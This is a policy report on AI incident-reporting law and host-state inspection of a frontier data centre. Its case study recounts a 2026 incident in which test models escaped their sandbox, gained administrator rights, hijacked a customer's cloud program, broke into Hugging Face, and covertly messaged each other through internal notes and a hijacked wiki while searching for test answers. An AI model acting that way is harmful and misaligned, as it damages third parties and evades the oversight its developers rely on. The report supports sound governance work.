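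### Security incidents and safety incidents

A security incident is a breach of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems, in which someone or something reads, alters or blocks what it should not. A safety incident is harm or near-harm that a model causes, with or without a breach.

| Event at Arden | Security incident? | Safety incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the cloud company's billing records | Yes | No |
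| An approved customer uses the model to plan a poisoning | No | Yes |
| The model breaks into another company's systems | Yes, for that company | Yes, for the developer |
| The model tries to leave its test environment and fails | Usually not | Yes, as near-harm |

The definitions also make different companies responsible for reporting. A security report normally comes from the company whose systems were broken into, and a safety report from the model's developer. When a model carries out the break-in, each company knows only part of what happened.

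Legal definitions of a safety incident tend to be narrower than the one above. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss does not qualify. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about the confusion.

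### Reporting duties in the EU, the UK and the United States

In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own. The table compares these AI laws with the main cybersecurity laws.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
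|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 directive | An incident that severely disrupts a company's services, costs it heavily or does considerable damage to others, or could do so | Mostly medium and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud and data-centre companies | National cyber response team or regulator | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for most other serious harm |
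| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | An incident with a significant impact on essential or digital services | Operators of those services, including larger data centres | The sector's regulator, with a copy to the national cyber response team | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 |
| US: Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | A substantial cyber incident | Companies in critical sectors that the final rule covers | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | 72 hours; 24 after paying a ransom |
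| California: Senate Bill 53 | A critical safety incident | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York: RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Large frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

These duties differ in legal force. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state applies it through its own law. The British row describes the Bill as ministers introduced it in November 2025, which leaves much detail to later regulations. The American federal duty comes from a 2022 statute but binds companies only through a final rule, which CISA postponed from October 2025 to 2026. California's law has applied since January 2026, but New York's has not yet taken effect.

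The AI laws are also less useful to security officials than they appear. California's list of critical safety incidents includes theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls is the only listed incident that doesn't require anyone to be harmed, but the deception must materially increase the risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. If a spy copied the weights at Arden and nobody got hurt, California's safety law would not require a report.

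### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran the tests in an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with its safeguards on.

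The models searched for the answers to their test. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What the models did | What people knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, left notes for each other on an internal server, then used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the unauthorised internet access in late May |
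| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on that server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8–9 July | Reached the internet again and took control of a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider | OpenAI had not yet detected this |
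| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its production workers and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked whether its own data were safe |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert |
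| 20 July | | The two companies compared stolen credentials and found the link |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its models' role |
| 26 August | | OpenAI published its full report |

When Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, it did not know who was responsible. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that this was how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same event.

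The public heard about Modal later still, on 29 July, when Nolan (2026) named the company in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had named it. Modal said its platform and the barriers between its customers had held. A company in the position of Arden's cloud provider could therefore truthfully say it had suffered no breach, even though a model had taken over a customer's program on its machines.

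OpenAI also had to correct its first account on a point that mattered legally. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the second model as a "pre-release model". A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A regulator that had read only the first account might have thought the model was about to go on sale.

### When each clock would have started

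The next table shows how the duties would apply to these events if each law had been in force and had covered the company named, which is a generous assumption. The dates for OpenAI assume that its reporting period began on 20 July, when it learned of its models' involvement.

| Law | Who would have reported | When the clock would have started | When the report was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Hugging Face | When it recognised the intrusion as significant, by 16 July at the latest | Warning by 17 July, notification by 19 July |
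| US federal statute | Hugging Face | The same | By 19 July |
| AI Act and code of practice | OpenAI | 20 July | 25 July |
| California | OpenAI, if the event counts as a critical safety incident | 20 July | 4 August |
| New York | OpenAI, on the same condition | 20 July | 23 July |
| UK Bill | Nobody, unless the break-in had significantly affected a British service | – | – |

Hugging Face's security reports would have been due before anybody knew that an OpenAI model was involved, so they would have described an attack by an unknown AI agent. That description would have been useful to a cyber agency, but it would not have identified which developer needed to stop what it was doing. OpenAI's safety reports would have explained the attack, but they would have arrived a week after it ended.

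California's condition is hard to apply here. Nobody died, so the event would have to qualify as deception that subverts the developer's controls. The models did get around those controls, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not whether they would escape. But exploiting a flaw in a server is not obviously the same as deceiving the people who run it, and lawyers could argue the question either way.

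If the reporting deadlines had instead run from 5 July, when OpenAI found that its agents had taken over an internal server, a 24-hour report would have reached a regulator by 6 July, the day before OpenAI restarted the tests. The code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, one day before the models got into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, too late to help prevent that breach.

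None of the security or safety laws clearly required a report on 5 July, when one would have been most useful. A takeover of an internal server is a security incident, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers or services, so the damage would probably have been below the reporting thresholds. In safety terms it was a near miss, which the AI Act's definition leaves out.

A regulator might not have acted on the warning. OpenAI's own responders had the evidence, blocked the routes they knew about and thought it was safe to continue. They did not recognize the significance of what a different team had seen in late May. An outsider who asked whether anything similar had happened before might have connected the two teams' observations, but that is a guess.

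Almost eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the discovery of the link to Hugging Face. Once OpenAI knew, it told the public within about a day. An earlier reporting trigger could therefore have brought disclosure forward by weeks, while a stricter deadline counted from 20 July would have made almost no difference.

### The EU inquiries and the research exemption

The EU is the first authority to test its AI reporting rules on these events. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, say that OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the Hugging Face incident. They argue that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

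The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By the end of August it had sent requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke publicly about requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and the Anthropic tests in which Claude entered outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

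Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations may follow that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission wants to know whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

Whether the Act applies at all is disputed. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also defines a "provider" as someone who puts a model on the market. Huxiu argues that together these definitions exempt an unreleased model from the duties to test, secure and report, however dangerous it is. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had raised similar doubts in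 October.

According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans reply that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A simpler argument in the Hugging Face case is that one of the two models was already on sale. According to OpenAI, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face machine and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI could answer that the version on sale had safeguards that the tested one lacked. But switching off a product's safeguards does not seem a good reason to free its maker from reporting what the product then does.

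That argument would fail if the research model had acted alone, and next time it might. A host should be especially wary of copying the European definition, because Arden's tenant trains its next model on the site, and many of the models there will be unreleased. The host could instead apply the duty to any frontier model trained, tested or run on its territory. Huxiu reports that Illinois already names development as a trigger in its AI safety law, though the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still depend on deployment.

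### Incidents that do no measurable harm

In a second OpenAI case, a model misbehaved but nobody could identify any damage. Agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and a Commission spokesperson later confirmed that the company had filed an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

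The spokesperson would not say when the report arrived. The Next Web points out that the date matters most, because the legal test is whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", and its leaders had known for weeks before saying anything in public. It is also unclear which deadline applied. Nobody had stolen anything, so the five-day limit for breaches does not clearly apply, and the 15-day limit applies only if there was serious harm.

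In another case, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about a security incident called "RubyGems" and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no official incident report. The Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies, so a company and the regulator can honestly disagree about whether the company has to file.

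In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for investigating and disclosing cases in which models behave in unintended ways, along with six reports from the previous six months. The scheme covers what the AI Act misses. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish and can change the scheme when it likes.

### Proposals for new reporting rules

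*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes the most demanding proposal. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could help contain the damage, examine the model and the developer's records, and order every relevant developer to improve its security and safety procedures.

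Ortega took this design from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, under which companies report near misses as well as accidents. His definition covers harmless misbehaviour. If a developer has claimed that its test environment keeps models off the internet, a model that reaches the internet weakens that claim, even if it does nothing there. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

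Ortega's scheme has two problems. First, it covers only models already in public use, so it would have missed the research model that did most of the damage. Ortega accepts that developers could in principle write such cases for internal models too, and what happened in July is a good reason to require them. Second, the developer writes the claims. A company that promises only "appropriate" isolation has made no claim that an event could weaken, so the agency would need to be able to reject a vague case before the tests begin.

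US Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, when OpenAI's models were already misusing the internal server. The bill would require companies to disclose significant AI risks and incidents. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), co-written by Janet Egan, supports mandatory reporting that covers internal models. It also calls for developers to report on their monitoring systems, since a company that can't see what its models do will have little to report. It cites the view of Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, that companies feel more pressure to disclose incidents that hurt outsiders than those that stay within their own systems.

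### The case for and against a single channel

The events of July are the best argument for sending all reports to one place. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, and OpenAI's responders knew by 5 July that OpenAI's agents had taken over a server of that kind. An official who had seen both reports could probably have connected them before the companies did on 20 July. In the EU, the reports would have gone to different offices, because NIS2 reports go to national authorities and AI Act reports go to the AI Office. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for cyber and data-protection reports, but it left out reports under the AI Act.

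The first objection to a single report concerns secrecy. A cyber agency will rightly want to keep an unrepaired software flaw secret, because anyone who learns of it can use it. OpenAI's investigation found several such flaws, but it also found facts that other developers needed quickly and that would not have helped attackers. For example, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. This suggests the simple precaution of giving models a way to give up. If both kinds of fact go into one classified file, other developers may not get that warning.

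Secrecy is a bigger problem for a host than for Washington. If Arden's tenant reported only to an American security agency, the host would learn of an incident on its own soil only if and when the Americans chose to share it.

The second objection is liability, since a report can become evidence against the company that files it. Huxiu observes that a person who had done what OpenAI's models did would have committed a series of crimes, and Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew whom it was accusing. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise it to say as little as the law allows, especially if the same form goes to the police. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But companies can also see that the two developers who disclosed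 the summer's incidents now face possible investigations. CNAS suggests removing some of the legal barriers by extending an American law on sharing cyber-threat information to AI risks, including misaligned models.

The third is that officials could receive more reports than they can read carefully. If the busy site imagined earlier had to report each of its 31 daily cases of a model exceeding its permissions, that site alone would send more than 11,000 reports a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has an annual budget of roughly $10 million, according to CNAS, so it could spend less than $900 on each report even if it did nothing else. Its British counterpart has about $88 million. Staff would soon start skimming, and they might miss an important report because it looked much like the others.

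These are good objections to a single file that everyone reads, but they are weaker against a shared first notice. Arden's host could require the developer or the cloud company, whichever finds the problem, to send one short notice to both the cyber agency and the safety regulator within 24 hours. It would cover what happened, which model or system was involved, whether the incident is still going on and who else may be affected. After that, technical details of the breach would go to the cyber agency under its secrecy rules, and a separate account of the model's behaviour would go to the safety regulator, which would publish what it safely could.

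The trigger for the notice has to cover both definitions. It could list a few events: somebody copies or alters model weights, a model reaches a system or network without permission, a safeguard fails in a way that could cause serious harm, or an outsider breaks into machines that hold a frontier model. Minor cases that the developer stopped inside the test environment could go into a monthly count, which would show a trend without requiring a notice for each one. An unauthorised connection to the internet would always need its own notice. Under that rule, the late-May discovery at OpenAI would have been reportable without anyone having to judge its severity.

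The law could reduce companies' fear of liability by barring prosecutors from using the first notice as evidence against a company that filed it promptly and honestly. Prosecutors could still use evidence from other sources, and victims could still sue. The notice should also be easy to correct, since OpenAI needed a week to describe its own model accurately.

A company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI's monitoring missed the wiki entirely. The host therefore needs a way for other people to report incidents, including staff with legal protection. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes an online tool that anyone can already use to report suspected infringements to the AI Office. A similar tool at Arden would let a company such as Hugging Face send the host evidence of a break-in before knowing whose model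 was responsible.

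## Whether a host state can check and enforce the conditions

A report about a break-in gives Arden's host a reason to investigate, but the investigation will achieve little unless inspectors can get access, understand what they find and make the companies fix any problems. Britain and the United States have both tried this with foreign-owned technology companies, though their inspectors never had to judge how an AI model behaves. The inspectors did fairly well at checking equipment, access and records, but less well at getting companies to change their habits.

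### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, supplied equipment for Britain's phone networks, which the government saw as a possible security risk. Under an agreement with the government, the company opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010, where specialists took its products apart to look for weaknesses. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) sets out the arrangement, which depended on keeping the staff independent of their employer. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's 39 employees needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the Oversight Board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

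The inspectors were good at finding faults. In 2018 they completed 39 product evaluations and told British phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. The NCSC blamed these on poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state.

Even so, the HCSEC Oversight Board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. One reason was that the inspectors read source code, which programmers write, while phone networks run binaries, the machine-readable files built from it. The board reported in 2019 that Huawei's build process was so disorderly that nobody could be confident the inspected code was the code in use. The centre had produced a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator could install that version. A year later it had matched eight builds, each as a separate project. Britain's four operators were also using five versions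 of the same 5G base station, which multiplied the work.

The other reason was that Huawei fixed individual faults but not their causes. It promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the HCSEC Oversight Board never saw a plan it found convincing. When Huawei fixed one serious set of flaws in 2019, it introduced another major flaw. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) credited the company with sustained progress on known faults, but found no overall improvement in quality during 2020. That year a contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to inspect.

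The United States made the inspectors' work even harder when it put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and later added the British subsidiary that owned the centre. The listings delayed some of the inspectors' tools and equipment. Huawei also began replacing American components, so the inspectors had new hardware to learn. Britain eventually stopped trying to manage the risk in 5G. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced orders to 35 operators to remove the company's equipment from public 5G networks by the end of 2027. The oversight committee has since closed, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, and "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it.

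Arden's inspectors could avoid the Banbury centre's worst technical problem, because chips that sign a record of the software they start can show whether it matches the approved version. But the board warned that a match is not evidence of quality or security, and this is also true for a model. The centre's timetable would also be too slow for AI, because it aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, and a developer may replace its best model several times in that period.

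The NCSC took the discovery of so many faults as a sign that the system was working. That is a fair view of the inspectors' work, but a host also needs a separate power to make a company act on their findings.

### American agreements with foreign-owned companies

The United States relies more on contracts. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the model for the investment agreement at Arden, can let a foreign investor buy into an American company on written conditions. It was monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, compared with about five in 2000. Typical conditions limit who can see certain data, keep computer networks separate or require approval before data moves to a new location.

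*Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed 19 agreements and found four main tools that officials use to check compliance. The sample was too small to represent all agreements.

| Tool | Agreements that used it | Equivalent at Arden |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff inside the company, often with government approval | 17 of 19 | A security officer whom the host can reject |
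| A right to enter, read records and interview staff | 16 of 19 | Visits by host inspectors |
| Specific written policies | 11 of 19 | Rules on who may change a safeguard |
| An outside auditor or monitor, paid by the company | 8 of 19 | An expert who checks the logs between visits |

Officials take specialists such as Navy engineers or Army chemists on their visits, and Arden's host could do the same with AI researchers. The monitors extend a small inspectorate cheaply, but they may hesitate to upset the company that pays them. American officials can reject a nominee and comment on the audit plan, which helps reduce this risk. A host could go further by choosing the monitor itself and billing the company.

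The penalties listed by CFIUS show how these tools fail. One company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders arranged the removal of all the independent directors, which left the security director's post vacant and the board's security committee unable to function. T-Mobile paid $60 million because it failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and was slow to report some of the incidents. The penalty came in 2024, about three years after the last violation. Arden's agreement should therefore name a deputy who takes over at once if the security officer leaves, and bar new training runs while both posts are vacant.

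CFIUS says that many breaches of its conditions do not lead to a penalty. It has sometimes sent only a letter, even when a company failed to keep unauthorised people away from restricted intellectual property. Leniency over a first, accidental breach is sensible because it encourages companies to admit breaches. GAO found in 2024 that CFIUS had no documented process for deciding on enforcement, which is harder to excuse. Every member had to agree to a penalty, and officials said they had struggled to respond to some violations.

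The number of inspections also varies from year to year. Pillsbury notes that officials made 40 site visits in 2025, about half the 79 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, a company with one agreement could expect a visit roughly every six years. The 2024 figure may have been unusually high, because the Treasury had nearly doubled its team over the preceding years, according to MLex (2026). Either way, a host that depends on another country's inspectors should expect their attention to vary with that country's priorities.

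### What inspectors know how to check

Much of this experience would carry over to Arden. An inspector can check whether everyone who holds a password passed vetting, match the chips in the racks to the delivery records, look for gaps in a log and test whether two networks are separate. The agreement specifies what each check should find, so two competent inspectors should reach the same verdict.

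A model's behaviour is much harder to inspect, because nobody can write down the right answer in that way. The model may also act differently when it recognises a test. METR's specialist reviewers had Anthropic's internal report but could still offer only a best guess about its models. The Banbury inspectors did examine how software behaved, but they were looking for familiar kinds of programming error.

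Ordinary inspectors could still check whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised, whether somebody with the power to stop the run read the results, and whether the run stopped when the plan required it. A specialist body such as the UK's AI Security Institute would have to judge whether they were the right tests. A host without such a body would have to rely on another country's.

### RAND's compliance models

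*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It then outlines four ways to improve security at AI developers.

| Model | Who checks | Main penalty | Security they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Government inspectors, and government hackers who test the defences | Fines, publicity, a halt to training or release | High |
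| Authorisation to sell to the US government | An accredited outside assessor chosen by the developer | Loss of government business | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | An outside auditor accredited by that body | Loss of the certificate, publicity | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Mostly the developer itself | None | Low |

The last model, relying on a company's word, burdens companies least, but the evidence is against it. The US health department at first let medical organisations assess their own data security, with few formal audits. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread failings. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for themselves. Audits in 2019 found basic weaknesses such as missing multi-factor authentication, and many contractors now need an independent assessment.

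Mitch and colleagues wrote for the US government, so a host would have to adapt their models. Few host states buy enough AI for a frontier developer to worry about losing their business. A host could instead tie authorisation to something the site needs, such as a grid connection or permission for the next building. An industry certificate would be the easiest to adopt, since the host would only have to require one. But Mitch and colleagues found that industry-run schemes in other sectors still depended on powers that governments had granted.

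All four models mainly address security, and even the strictest would need a different timetable for safety. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report on their security every quarter. The first phase of Stargate UAE could complete a training run of that size in 12 days, so seven consecutive runs could start and finish between two reports. Arden's host should tie its checks to events, such as the start of a large run or a major change to a safeguard.

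### What a host can demand, and what stands in the way

A host can pass a law that lets its inspectors enter the building, count the chips, read the door and network logs, and question the cloud company's local staff. It can also order the site to shut down. It would find it harder to learn what happens inside the machines. With confidential computing, the cloud company does not hold the keys, so a court order against it would produce nothing readable. The developer's test results and internal messages are in California. The host could partly address this by requiring the developer to lodge specified records with a local representative before each large run.

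American rules are a second obstacle to inspection. A licence can restrict who enters the site, and US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if nothing leaves the building. Morgan Lewis warns that companies may face competing obligations in different countries. If host law required an inspection that American law forbade, the companies would probably follow American law. An export violation can already cost nearly $375,000, and a bill in Congress would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $1 billion shipment of chips, that could be $4 billion. The host therefore needs the US government's written agreement that its inspectors may enter and see what they need, and should get it before the chips arrive.

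Encryption cannot stop a host state from shutting the site down, but a shutdown would cut off every customer in the region. No government would do that over a late report, and the companies know it. Smaller penalties are more credible, such as a deadline for repairs, followed by a fine, and then a ban on new training runs while the existing service continues.

### The policies of four hosts

The laws of four actual or would-be hosts, as they stood in January 2026, contain more security than safety.

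| Host | Security terms | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Ministers can attach conditions to some investments under the National Security and Investment Act. A bill then before Parliament would regulate larger data centres. | No binding duties on frontier developers. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement. |
| Japan | Foreign investors need advance clearance for many stakes in data-processing companies. | The AI Promotion Act lets the government investigate and give advice, but sets no fines. |
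| South Korea | Data-centre operators must protect their facilities. | The AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. |
| Norway | Data-centre operators must register and maintain adequate security. | None of its own in force. The government planned to adopt the EU's AI Act. |

South Korea is the only one of the four with both security and safety terms in binding law. Its safety duty covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but the maximum fine under the Korean Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Mitch and colleagues suggest a fine of at least $100,000 for a moderate violation such as a late incident report. The Act is aimed at companies that provide AI products or services, so it may not cover a model that a foreign developer trains in the country and uses only internally.

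None of these laws seems to be written for a site like Arden. The security terms mostly bind whoever owns or operates the building, and the safety terms, where there are any, concern whoever supplies the model. A developer that rents chips to train an unreleased model could be covered by neither.

### Whether the companies would leave

Hosts may fear that strict conditions would drive the companies away. The cloud company is fairly easy to keep once it has built the site, because it cannot move the building. The developer can leave more easily, since it can finish its contract and train the next model in another country, though a service for nearby users is harder to move. Duties on the cloud company are therefore likely to last, while duties on training work best if other hosts impose them too.

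Before construction, the host's bargaining power depends on how badly the companies need its electricity. Brookings notes that a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, and that some American counties have suspended new data centres. These constraints help a host with spare electricity. But the United States is still among the fastest countries at supplying power to new sites, and rival hosts offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies.

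There is little evidence of how companies respond to strict conditions. The G42 executive who complained of losing customers to laxer competitors had an obvious interest in saying so. A developer that faces years of delay at home would probably not give up a good site because of inspections, logs and a notice before each large run, which cost little compared with the chips. It might well leave if a regulator could delay a run for months, or if the host's intelligence service could gain access to the weights.

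The host's leverage also weakens as the chips age, because it will need American permission, or at least goodwill, to replace them. Its best chance to get conditions in writing is before it grants the land and power. If the site grows in stages, each new stage gives it another chance to negotiate them.

### Relying on Washington or writing its own rules

A small host has good reasons to rely on the exporting state's conditions. The United States can stop future shipments, which companies fear more than a local fine. It also has experienced investigators, whom the companies already have to satisfy. A second set of rules adds cost and, if badly written, could contradict the first. The Banbury centre had 39 cleared specialists working on a single manufacturer's products, and few hosts could easily find that many.

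Ordinary chip shipments to hosts such as the UK and Japan generally need no American licence, so they carry no licence conditions for the host to rely on. Where there is a licence, its publicly known terms are mostly about keeping China out. Washington can drop a condition without asking the host, as it did with the control on model weights, and it does not have to tell the host what its inspectors find. The Huawei case shows that even a close ally can disrupt a host's inspections while pursuing aims of its own.

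For security, the host state can adopt American standards and accept American audits, provided that it sees the full results. It should write its own law for what the United States has no particular reason to provide: a right of entry, notice of large training runs, a safety plan, incident reports and the power to stop a run. Such a law could be short, and it would still apply if American policy changed.

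Hosts could also share the cost of the specialists. The Banbury inspectors gained nothing from other countries' analysis, because they had no evidence that Huawei sold the same versions elsewhere. With AI, however, digital fingerprints can show whether two sites are running the same model with the same filters. If the fingerprints match, the results of a test at a site in Seoul could also be used for one in Manchester.
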